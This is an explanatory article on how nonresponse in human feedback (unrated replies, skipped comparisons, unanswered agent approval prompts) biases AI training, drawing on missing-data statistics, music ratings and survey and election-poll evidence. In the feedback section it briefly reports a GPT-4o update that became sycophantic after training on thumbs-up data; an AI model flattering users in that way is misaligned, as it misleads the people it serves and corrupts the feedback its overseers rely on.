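# How an AI system should interpret refusal, abstention and silence from the people it asks for oversight

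## What can it mean when a person does not answer an AI?

Modern AI systems depend on human judgment, both in training and in use. Companies pay people to compare a model's answers, and chat services invite users to rate replies. Agents, which are AI systems that can run commands or fill in web forms on someone's behalf, stop to ask for permission. Each of these is a *request*, in which a system or its developers ask a person for a judgment. Many requests yield no usable judgment, and *nonresponse* is the general term for that outcome, whatever the reason.

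Nonresponse is hard to interpret because it has many causes, and they support different conclusions. Someone who leaves a reply unrated may be satisfied with it or may have closed the window in disgust, and the missing rating doesn't show which.

### Where AI systems ask for judgment

The best-known setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's judgments. A paid *rater* reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic in which raters marked their preference on an eight-step scale. The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who saw no difference still had to lean one way. Other interfaces use five steps with a "tie" in the centre. Anthropic, like other developers, reduced each mark to a record of which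 answer beat the other.

*Users*, the people who use a finished product, are asked for less, often just to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. They have no obligation to respond, and mostly they don't. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 38,992, under 4%, contained any feedback, and much of that was as terse as "wrong". Companies still train on this limited feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) blames several changes acting together, and adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. It does not report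 how many users pressed neither button.

Agents also ask clarifying questions in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its programming agent, by the reason for stopping. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of turns, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval before acting in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

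A person may ignore an AI's question because they have already answered it. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, the agents asked 609 questions across all models and tasks. Of these, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 24% were about something the user had left out, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Users tended to leave requirements unsaid when they wanted information looked up, but only two models asked a question in more than 5% of those cases: GPT-6 Astra in 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%.

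Approval prompts are the most consequential requests, because an action depends on the reply. Before deleting files, for example, the agent pauses and asks a *reviewer*, the person whose approval it needs. Anthropic's developer documentation lists the possible replies: the reviewer can approve the action, approve it with changes, reject it, suggest an alternative or give the agent a different task. All of these are answers that the agent can use, so it should not treat a rejection as a refusal to answer.

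### How comparisons become a reward model

A *reward model* is a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, whose scores then steer the training of the main model. Developers begin with a pile of records of the form "for this prompt, the rater preferred answer A to answer B". They take a language model and alter its last stage so that, given a prompt and an answer, it outputs one number, the score. At first the scores mean nothing. To tie them to people's choices, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, an equation for contests between pairs:

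P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 73%. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change any prediction.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave it. With A one point ahead, a rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31 and training widens the gap, while a rater who picks B adds 1.31 and training narrows it. Once the scores predict choices well enough, the developers train the main model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring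 answers more likely.

The formula allows only two outcomes, A or B, whose probabilities sum to one. It has no term for a rater who chose neither, and the penalties cover only recorded choices. Suppose a hundred people receive the same pair, and thirty choose A, ten choose B and sixty give no answer. The best fit to the forty answers is a 75% preference for A, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between A and B. The gap would be the same whether the sixty had gone home, could not read the language, or thought both answers were very bad.

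### Four cases and their causes

A request can fail to produce a usable judgment in four ways:

- *Refusal* is a deliberate decision not to answer, made known to the system. A user who dismisses a question and types "I'd rather not say" has refused.
- *Abstention* means choosing an offered option such as "unsure", "skip" or "cannot judge". It exists only where the interface provides for it. A "tie" is something else, since a rater who marks two answers as equally good has judged them.
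- *Silence* is no reply at all, so that the system cannot tell whether the person saw the request.
- A *low-effort answer* is a reply given without the thought the request needed. In the record it looks like a real judgment.

Low-effort answers are easy to overlook because the record seems complete. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits. The 97% proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. In a controlled test, however, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command in the middle of a session, and only 143 (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their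 own at risk, so developers working on real projects may well do better. Even so, an approval in the log is weak evidence that anybody read the command.

Some requests never reach anyone because the person is away or does not notice them. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how they deal with chatbots. The five with little experience of complex tasks rarely gave feedback, some because they had not known they could and some because ChatGPT had never asked them to. Occasionally the software does not display the question, as Robert_Babaev reports of a coding tool in *Cursor thinking I skipped questions*.

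Other people see the request but find it too much trouble, perhaps because they are short of time or don't care about the outcome. Several of the experienced users in the interviews said they sent the same prompt again out of laziness, or pasted the output and moved on when a deadline was near. Others don't answer because they don't know enough about the subject or can't put the problem into words. One interviewee held back because they were still learning from the model's response. Another could see the fault but not describe it: "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it".

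Some people could answer but would rather not. A rater who has to choose between two pieces of dangerous medical advice may object to the question. Someone who discussed a divorce or an illness may not want to rate the conversation, because a rating could draw a stranger's attention to it. Others may distrust the company or the whole feedback process. One interviewee stopped giving feedback once a system had got basic things wrong more than twice, which is reasonable when feedback changes nothing.

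Finally, a person may be content and see no need to comment. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback they give when asked, and allow that non-engagement can count as "silent agreement". They also note that people tend to use an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down for very good or very bad replies, which would leave the middling ones unrated. The interviews include a different kind of silent user, who accepts a poor answer and fixes it by hand because that is quicker than complaining. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common such users are, but they do show that a person can be silent without being satisfied. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), on a small language model that learns from users' reactions, is more cautious and does not treat silence, or moving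 on without a word, as a clear verdict.

The table gives examples of how causes and cases combine. Others are possible.

| Cause | Refusal | Abstention | Silence | Low-effort answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | – | – | Nobody is at the desk | – |
| Lack of time | Replies "not now" | Presses "skip" | Means to return and forgets | Clicks the first option |
| Lack of knowledge | Says a specialist should judge | Chooses "cannot judge" | Closes the page | Guesses |
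| Objection to the question | Says neither answer is acceptable | Presses "skip" | Walks away | Picks either one to get past it |
| Distrust | Declines to help train the product | Chooses "unsure" to stay uncommitted | Ignores every prompt | Gives bland praise |
| Contentment | – | Presses "skip" on the rating box | Uses the answer and leaves | Approves without reading |

Every cause in the table can lead to silence, so silence is the hardest of the three to interpret. A refusal narrows down the possible causes much more, because the person must have seen the request and will sometimes say what was wrong with it. Abstention falls between the two, and how much a developer can learn from it depends on the buttons offered. A person might press "skip" for almost any reason, while "cannot judge" suggests a lack of knowledge, if people use it honestly.

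### What a single blank leaves out

A log that records only whether a question was answered or left blank loses much of this detail. Refusals, abstentions and silences all become the same empty field, and low-effort answers are mixed in with genuine ones. If two hundred raters skip a comparison because both answers are in Finnish, a developer who can see the reason would send the pair to Finnish speakers, but one who sees only blanks might conclude that the answers were too close to call, or drop the pair. Detail can also be lost before anything is logged. Cursor, the coding tool mentioned above, for a time used the same words to report a dropped connection and a deliberate skip to its agent, as a user documented in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*.

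Survey researchers stopped treating all missing responses as one category long ago. *Standard Definitions* (2023), published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), groups the final codes for every case in a sample into four broad categories: interviews, nonrespondents, people who were not eligible for the survey, and cases whose eligibility could not be established. Researchers use these codes to calculate separate rates for response, cooperation, refusal and contact. AAPOR warns that a response rate cannot by itself show how much error nonresponse has caused. Knowing what happened to each case lets researchers look for that error and its possible reasons. An AI developer who records every unanswered request the same way can calculate a response rate but not much else.

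A system could easily keep better records by noting whether a request arrived, whether it appeared on the screen, and whether the person dismissed it, pressed "skip" or let it expire. Even careful records would leave some ambiguity, because a hurried person and a distrustful one could produce the same entry.

### Learning from a missing answer and acting without one

When a person does not answer, an AI system has to decide whether the nonresponse should change its estimate of what that person, or people generally, prefer. It also has to decide what to do while it has no answer. It can get one of these decisions right and the other wrong.

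A sample program in Anthropic's documentation asks for permission to run a command and treats any input other than "y" as a denial. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to act, because it prevents a stray keystroke from running the command. But it would be a mistake to infer from such a denial that the reviewer objected to the command, since they may simply have hit the wrong key. If the reviewer types nothing, the agent stays paused indefinitely.

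Developers can usually wait to decide what to learn from silence. They can gather thousands of missing responses and check whether the gaps depend on recorded details, such as the hour or the language, or on the unseen answers themselves. This determines how much the gaps distort what they learn. An agent deciding whether to act has only one reviewer and one command to consider, and waiting can do harm if, for example, a server is failing in the meantime. An unused thumbs button raises only the question of what to learn, because the user already has the reply. An unanswered approval prompt also raises the question of how to act, and the agent has to decide that long before anyone can work out what the silence meant.

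## When does missing feedback distort what a system learns?

Suppose a chat service sends 1,000 replies, each with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and 600 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press a button 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 20% of the time. These percentages are *response propensities*, meaning the probability that a given person answers a given request. The log then contains 30 good ratings and 80 bad ones. A developer who divides 30 by 110 will conclude that the service satisfies 27% of its users, when the true figure is 60%.

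This error came from the difference between the two groups' response rates, not from the low overall rate. If both groups had rated 11% of the time, the log would still hold 110 ratings, but 66 of them (60%) would be good. A shortage of ratings makes an estimate noisier, but it biases the estimate only when the people who respond would answer differently from the people who don't.

### Three types of missing data

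The usual classification of such problems goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. Little and Rubin's textbook later distinguished three types of missing data. Splitting the 1,000 replies by topic helps show how they differ. The 500 replies to coding questions satisfied 400 users, and the 500 that helped with writing satisfied 200.

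Ratings are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a response does not depend on the rating a person would give or on anything else about the case. This would happen if the service showed the buttons under a randomly chosen 11% of replies and everyone who saw them pressed one. Every proportion in the log would then match the proportion across all replies, apart from random sampling error.

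Ratings are *missing at random* when the chance that a rating is missing depends only on things the service recorded. The name is misleading because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose people rate 4% of coding replies and 18% of writing replies, whether or not they are satisfied. The log then contains 52 good ratings out of 110, or 47%, which is too low because most of the ratings come from writing, the weaker topic. The shares within each topic are still correct, at 80% for coding and 40% for writing. The developer knows how many replies went to each topic, so they can average the two shares and get back to 60%.

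Ratings are *missing not at random* when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been, even after accounting for everything recorded. This is the case in the opening example. If 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave ratings in both topics, satisfaction in the log is 50% for coding and 14% for writing. Splitting the log by topic doesn't remove the bias, because dissatisfied users are over-represented within each topic.

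The type of missingness depends on what the service records as well as on how people behave. In the second case, 8.7% of satisfied users and 14.5% of dissatisfied users responded across all topics. If the service had not logged the topic, the developer could not have explained that difference from the records, and the same feedback would have been missing not at random.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that statisticians had used the term "missing at random" inconsistently. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2023) explain in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* that Rubin's definition concerns the pattern of gaps in the data at hand, whereas many later writers took it as a claim about how gaps arise in general. The general reading suits feedback better because developers keep collecting ratings and need a method that will also work on future ones.

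### How large the error is

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the gap between the average of the answers received and the average over everyone:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of cases with a response, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer over all cases, which measures how much people's answers vary. The term ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, and negative if dissatisfied users respond more often.

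For the 1,000 replies, a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied user as 0. f is 0.11, the middle term is √(0.89/0.11), or 2.84, and σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. Of all replies, 3% both satisfied the user and received a rating. If rating and satisfaction were unrelated, that share would be 0.11 × 0.6, or 6.6%. Dividing the difference, −0.036, by the product of the standard deviations of responding (0.313) and satisfaction (0.49) gives a correlation ρ of about −0.235. Multiplying the three terms gives −0.327, which is the drop from 60% to 27%.

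The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds regardless of why people don't respond. But it assumes the recorded answers are accurate, and a careless thumbs-up would add a separate error.

More data of the same kind does not help. If the service grows to a million replies, the log will hold 30,000 good ratings and 80,000 bad ones, and none of the three terms will change. The usual 95% confidence interval will shrink from 19–36% to 27.0–27.5%, around the same wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The same paper shows how to express the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size. By that measure, the 110 ratings and the 110,000 ratings are each about as accurate as true verdicts on two replies picked at random.

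Much smaller correlations also distort estimates. From polling data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be no more accurate than one based on a random sample of about 400.

Raising the response rate may not help either. Suppose the service makes its buttons bigger and both propensities double, to 10% and 40%. The log now has 60 good ratings and 160 bad ones, so the share of good ratings is still 27%. In Meng's formula, f rises, but the correlation strengthens to −0.355 and exactly cancels the gain. The estimate improves only if the two groups' propensities become more alike. If the change had doubled the propensity of satisfied users alone, the log would have 60 good ratings and 80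 bad ones, and the share of good ratings would be 43%.

### When the damage is limited

A reward model has to predict how people's verdicts vary with the content of a reply. It can sometimes learn this from a log of verdicts even if the log's overall average is a badly wrong estimate of the share of users the service satisfies.

Missing feedback need not distort what a system learns if whether people respond depends only on recorded features. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal illustrate this with a scatterplot in which most of the missing points are on the left. Fewer points remain there, but they are still spread around the true line, so a regression can recover it. Similarly, if people often leave long replies unrated only because of their length, the few ratings those replies get will still be a fair sample of what people think of them. In comparisons, raters may skip difficult pairs more often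 than easy ones, but the recorded choices will still show the right split for a given pair if those who lean towards A skip it as often as those who lean towards B.

The model does have to be well specified, meaning that it includes the features that affect ratings and has the right shape. A reward model normally receives only the prompt and the reply, so if users in one country rate more often and also have different tastes, recording their country elsewhere in the log will not prevent distortion. If the relationship between satisfaction and reply length is curved, a straight line fitted mostly to short replies can be far off for long ones.

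In the second case, responding depends only on the answer, as in the opening example, where satisfied users respond at 5% and dissatisfied users at 20% whatever the topic. The odds are the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. For coding, the true odds are 400 to 100, or 4, and the logged odds are 20 to 20, or 1. For writing, the true odds are 200 to 300, or 0.67, and the logged odds are 10 to 60, or 0.17. In both topics the logged odds are a quarter of the true odds, because satisfied users respond at a quarter of the rate of dissatisfied users.

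A logistic model predicts the logarithm of the odds as an intercept, which is the same for every reply, plus each feature multiplied by its slope. Dividing all the odds by four subtracts the same amount from every logarithm, so the intercept changes by ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39, and the slopes don't change. Coding has six times the odds of writing, both in reality and in the logged data. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that medical researchers can still estimate the slopes correctly when they recruit people with a disease at a far higher rate than people without it.

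A reward model trained on such ratings would score every reply 1.39 points too low but still rank them correctly. The error is harmless when choosing the better of two replies, since only the difference between scores matters. It would mislead a developer who used the scores as absolute measures, for example to withdraw any feature with predicted satisfaction below 60%.

Response rates can even differ between topics, so long as the ratio between the two propensities is the same in each. If coding users responded at 10% and 40% and writing users at 5% and 20%, the logged odds would still be a quarter of the true odds for both topics. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) describes the range of conditions under which slopes remain unbiased as "surprisingly wide".

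### When rankings go wrong

The protection fails when the ratio varies with the content. Suppose coding users mostly speak up when the code doesn't run, so that 2.5% of the satisfied ones and 50% of the dissatisfied ones respond, while writing users respond 10% of the time either way. Coding then gets 10 good ratings and 50 bad ones, and writing gets 20 good and 30 bad. Writing looks much better than coding, although coding satisfies twice as many users.

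| Who responds | Coding: good / bad | Writing: good / bad | Overall satisfaction in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the truth) | 400 / 100 (80%) | 200 / 300 (40%) | 60% |
| 11% of users, at random | 44 / 11 (80%) | 22 / 33 (40%) | 60% |
| 4% for coding, 18% for writing | 16 / 4 (80%) | 36 / 54 (40%) | 47% |
| 5% of satisfied, 20% of dissatisfied | 20 / 20 (50%) | 10 / 60 (14%) | 27% |
| Depends on both topic and satisfaction | 10 / 50 (17%) | 20 / 30 (40%) | 27% |

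The last two rows have the same totals, 30 good ratings and 80 bad, and the same average propensities, 5% and 20%, but only one of them reverses the ranking. The logged odds for a topic are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of its two propensities. Coding's true odds are six times those of writing, so the order flips when coding users' tilt towards complaint is more than six times that of writing users. In the row that reverses the ranking, it is twenty times. A difference of less than six times would preserve the order but still distort the size of the gap.

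Reward models mostly compare replies to the same prompt, so a mistake about topics may have little effect on them. But the same arithmetic applies to features of the reply, such as length. If people who dislike a long reply often gave up before they reached the feedback buttons, long replies would collect fewer complaints per failure than short ones, and the reward model would learn to favour length.

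This can happen even when people follow the same rule for every kind of content. Satisfaction comes in degrees, but a thumbs button records only up or down. If people are more likely to click when they are angrier, and broken code makes them angrier than dull prose, coding complaints will be over-represented. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* (2023) examines this situation in epidemiology, where researchers often reduce a continuous measurement to yes or no. If the measurement only weakly affects who responds, the bias in the slopes is very small even when most of the data are missing. The bias grows as the link becomes stronger and as more data go missing. A developer can therefore rely on the intercept result more safely when people's strength of feeling has little effect on whether they click.

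### Evidence from music ratings

Some of the earliest evidence of how people choose what to rate comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from their own and others' ratings. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) studied LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, which influenced what their station played. In August and September 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with those the same people had chosen to give in ordinary use, focusing on 5,400 listeners who had given at least ten ratings that way.

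Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and outside it, and the two ratings agreed well, so harsher rating in the survey does not explain the difference. When asked, 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

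The researchers also used the random ratings to estimate how likely an opinion was to reach the log. The probability was 1.4% for a one-star opinion, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. These figures are hard to reconcile with listeners' claim that they usually rate songs they hate. Listeners had probably steered their stations towards music they liked and seldom heard the rest, so many ratings were missing because the listener had never heard the song. This bias makes songs look better liked than they are, which is the opposite of the bias in the chat example. A developer who assumes that feedback always over-represents complaints could therefore correct it in the wrong direction.

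The bias had a large effect on predictions. Marlin and colleagues trained a standard model on the ratings people had chosen to give and tested it on the random songs, where its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. A version that took the five response probabilities into account was off by 0.71. When the standard model was allowed to sort listeners into more groups, it matched the chosen ratings more closely but did slightly worse on the random songs. The usual way of testing a recommender would have missed this, because it tests on held-back chosen ratings, which have the same bias. A developer who checks a reward model only against held-back feedback could miss the same kind of bias.

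The researchers caution that a difference between the two sets of ratings does not by itself prove that the data are missing not at random, since a richer model might explain the difference using recorded information. They therefore base their argument on both the ratings and the survey answers. They also randomised only the songs. The listeners had joined by clicking a link, so the study provides no evidence about people who would never volunteer.

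### Why the log cannot reveal the type

It would be convenient if a developer could inspect a log and tell which type of missingness it suffers from. For the 1,000 replies, the log contains 30 good ratings, 80 bad ratings and 890 blanks. The developer wants to know the true satisfaction rate, but the counts also depend on the response propensities of satisfied and dissatisfied users, and many combinations fit:

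| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 8.9% |
| 27% | 11% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 80% |

Each of the four rows produces 30 good ratings and 80 bad ones, so even a million replies would not show which row is correct. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Satisfaction here is not identified without an assumption about who responds. If the developer assumes that both groups respond at the same rate, the result is the second row, which is wrong in this case. The developer also cannot estimate Meng's correlation from the ratings alone, because they come only from people who responded.

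Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, make the same point about feedback on language models, where each topic gives two equations with three unknowns. They treated GPT-4's scores for 10,232 replies as the truth and simulated users who were more likely to respond when dissatisfied, to a degree that varied by topic. The true share of good replies was 62%, but the raw feedback showed 26%. A model that assumed all users within a topic were equally likely to respond estimated 36%. Another, which started from rough expectations about how often users press each button, estimated 55%. The two models predicted the observed ratings almost equally well, so a developer choosing between them by fit would have had little reason to prefer the better one. Because the bias was built into the simulation, it cannot show how strongly real users behave this way.

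Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) give a general proof in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model in which the gaps depend on the unseen answers, they construct one in which data are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well. They fit the original model to the data, keep everything it implies about the observed answers, and replace its predictions of the missing answers with those it gives for all people with the same recorded answers, regardless of who responded. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, a developer could equally suppose that coding satisfies 17% of users, writing satisfies 40%, and satisfaction has no effect on who responds.

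Molenberghs and colleagues use the example of a survey taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia, in which many people answered "don't know". They tried nine models of the missing answers, and the estimated share of people who would turn out and vote yes ranged from 74% to 89%. Two of the models matched every observed count perfectly but filled in the missing answers very differently. The actual figure was 88.5%, close to the 89.2% they estimated by assuming that answers were missing at random, and they take this as support for using that assumption in a main analysis. But this is only one case, and nobody could have known from the survey beforehand that the assumption would work.

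The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that inference from incomplete data relies on "subjective, untestable assumptions" about the missing values. Information from outside the log, such as the vote in Slovenia or the random songs at Yahoo!, can replace some of these assumptions. When Marlin and colleagues had their model learn the response probabilities mainly from the ordinary ratings, it still beat the standard model but did much worse than the version that took them from the random songs. What it learned implied that almost every missing rating was two stars.

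## What have surveys found about people who do not respond?

Survey researchers can sometimes find out how people who did not respond would have answered. Election results and vaccination counts include those people, so researchers can compare a survey's estimate with the actual figure. Developers who train AI systems on feedback can rarely make such a comparison.

### People who never take part and questions they skip

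In early 2021 the US Census Bureau invited about a million households per round to take the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey about life during the pandemic. Between 6.6% and 7.8% responded. The other households are examples of *unit nonresponse*, in which someone in the sample gives no answers. About a quarter of the people who responded did not give their income. This is *item nonresponse*, in which a person takes part but leaves a particular question blank.

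Researchers treat skipped questions (item nonresponse) separately from questionnaires that are never returned because they know much more about people who answered some of the questions. Someone who withholds their income may still have given their age, education and race, which help to predict it. For a household that never replied, the bureau has little beyond the address. Researchers can reduce item nonresponse by redesigning the question, such as by adding a "no opinion" option, but this has no effect on people who never open the questionnaire.

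Researchers must decide how to treat people who skip even one question. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (Andridge, 2023) describes how two surveys handled people who did not say whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Household Pulse Survey counted them as unvaccinated. A survey on Facebook, run with Carnegie Mellon University, left them out, which removed 6–7% of its respondents.

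Unit nonresponse has different causes too. A *noncontact* is a person the researchers failed to reach, perhaps because they work long hours, while a refuser received the request and declined. Noncontacts are likely to distort estimates of time spent at home, while refusals are likely to distort estimates of how people feel about the topic or the organisation asking. They also need different remedies, since calling in the evening may reach a shift worker but won't persuade someone who distrusts the government. Researchers running online surveys often can't tell the two apart, because they get no reply whether a person missed the email or chose to ignore it.

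Some people never had a chance to respond. The Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address for only about 80% of the homes on its list, so it could not invite the rest. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem, and a response rate calculated from the invitations leaves these homes out.

### Response rates are a poor guide to bias

*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008) is the best-known attempt to measure how closely nonresponse rates and nonresponse bias are related. Groves and Peytcheva collected 59 studies that had some information about the nonrespondents, for example from administrative records, an earlier screening interview or a later follow-up, and compared respondents with the full sample on 959 estimates. A National Academies report on survey nonresponse summarises the result as very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured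 bias.

Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey. The response rate cannot explain that variation, because it is the same for every question. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, of whom 300 do voluntary work. If 60% of the volunteers and 30% of the others answer a survey, 180 of the 390 respondents are volunteers, so the survey's estimate is that 46% of residents volunteer, when the true figure is 30%. If half of each group owns a car, the same survey's estimate of car ownership is correct.

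The response rate does limit how large the bias can be. If 95% of people respond, the missing 5% can change a percentage by at most five points, but if only 5% respond, the missing people could change it by almost any amount.

### Why people take part

Leverage-salience theory, which Groves, Singer and Corning proposed in 2000, explains why bias would vary in this way. Each feature of a survey request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment, can make a person more or less willing to respond. This effect is the feature's *leverage*, and its size and direction differ from person to person. *Salience* is how prominent the request makes the feature. A keen gardener may agree to a survey that opens by mentioning gardens but ignore the same questionnaire when the invitation calls it a "household study".

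In one study, researchers sent a questionnaire to people whose involvement in their communities they had already measured. More involved people were more likely to return it, but the difference was much smaller among those who received a cash incentive. Money gave people with little interest in the subject another reason to reply. A survey that relies on interest alone will therefore tend to overstate how common the traits and views associated with that interest are.

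The theory is harder to use for prediction. In later experiments, Groves and colleagues (2006) tried to create bias by choosing topics that would attract some people more than others, and the results were mixed.

### The vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed an unusually clear test of survey accuracy, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of people vaccinated. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's counts with three surveys, including a small online panel run by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos.

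| Survey | Typical number of responses | Share of those invited who took part | Error by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | about 1% | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | about 50% | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys overestimated how many adults were vaccinated. At its worst, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. A random sample that small is typically off by around 15 percentage points, yet the survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart. The 50% response rate for Axios-Ipsos counts only people who had already joined the panel, so its true participation rate was lower.

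Both large surveys weighted their answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matched the population. The Household Pulse Survey matched the population on age, sex, education, race and state, and still overestimated vaccination. Vaccinated people were therefore probably more willing to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age and education.

Andridge tested whether this could explain the error. She used respondents' demographic details to predict whether they were vaccinated, then compared the average prediction among respondents with the average for all adults. The difference showed how far the surveys over-represented demographic groups more likely to be vaccinated. She then varied an assumption about how much responding depended on vaccination itself, from not at all to entirely. At the midpoint, she assumed that respondents' underlying tendency to be vaccinated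 was skewed by the same number of standard deviations as the demographic prediction.

The resulting ranges contained the official figure in every round of both surveys, while the surveys' own intervals contained it only twice. The midpoint was close to the truth for Facebook throughout, but overcorrected the early Household Pulse figures. These results support the nonresponse explanation without proving it. The method assumes that any hidden skew is in the same direction as the visible one, and it would have adjusted the estimates in the wrong direction if unvaccinated people had been especially eager to respond.

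Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped design the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination but dispute how much that matters. They say it was built to detect changes and compare places. By early May its ranking of states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Even in late March, when the states had similar rates and the survey ranked them poorly, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. As with the chat ratings in the previous section, the survey could be badly wrong about an average and still useful for a ranking.

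They also point out that some of the error may have come from inaccurate answers. The two large surveys asked directly whether the respondent had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option. People embarrassed to admit they were unvaccinated may have found that version easier to answer honestly. This remains speculation, since nobody had tested the wordings against each other. The possibility matters because Bradley and colleagues had analysed the error with Meng's formula, which assumes that answers are accurate.

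Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that a survey's bias can grow even when people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their example, half the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to respond. When the vaccination rates in the two halves are 20% and 10%, the true average is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When the rates reach 80% and 40%, the true average is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%, so the error grows from three points to twelve.

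### The election polls

In 2020, polls overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. The national error, regardless of which candidate it favored, was the largest in 40 years. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), a report for AAPOR, the survey researchers' association, investigated the causes.

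They ruled out several popular explanations as the main cause. Voters who decided in the last week were as likely to choose Biden as Trump. Most polls had weighted by education, which many had not done in 2016. Trump supporters did not seem to be lying to interviewers, since polls without an interviewer had the same problem and the errors were larger in races for senator and governor, where Trump was not a candidate.

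Clinton and colleagues concluded that unit nonresponse caused at least some of the error. They could not say whether too few Republicans had answered or whether the Republicans who answered were unusually favourable to Biden. Weighting by party can fix the first problem but not the second. By calling the polls fake, Trump may have turned answering them into a political act that his strongest supporters avoided. The asker would then have had negative leverage, but the researchers could not test this explanation without knowing how nonrespondents had voted.

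*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) found that polls overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points across all offices in 2024, down from 4.6 in 2020. The task force also obtained individual responses from several dozen polls and weighted them in different ways. Without weights, the polls leaned towards the Democrats by 8.6 points on average. Weighting by demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding how people had voted in 2020 reduced it to 3.4, although some polls lacked that information. Past vote removed error that demographics had left, so response was related to politics even among people of similar age, race and education. In Republican-leaning counties, Republicans were still harder to reach than their Democratic neighbours.

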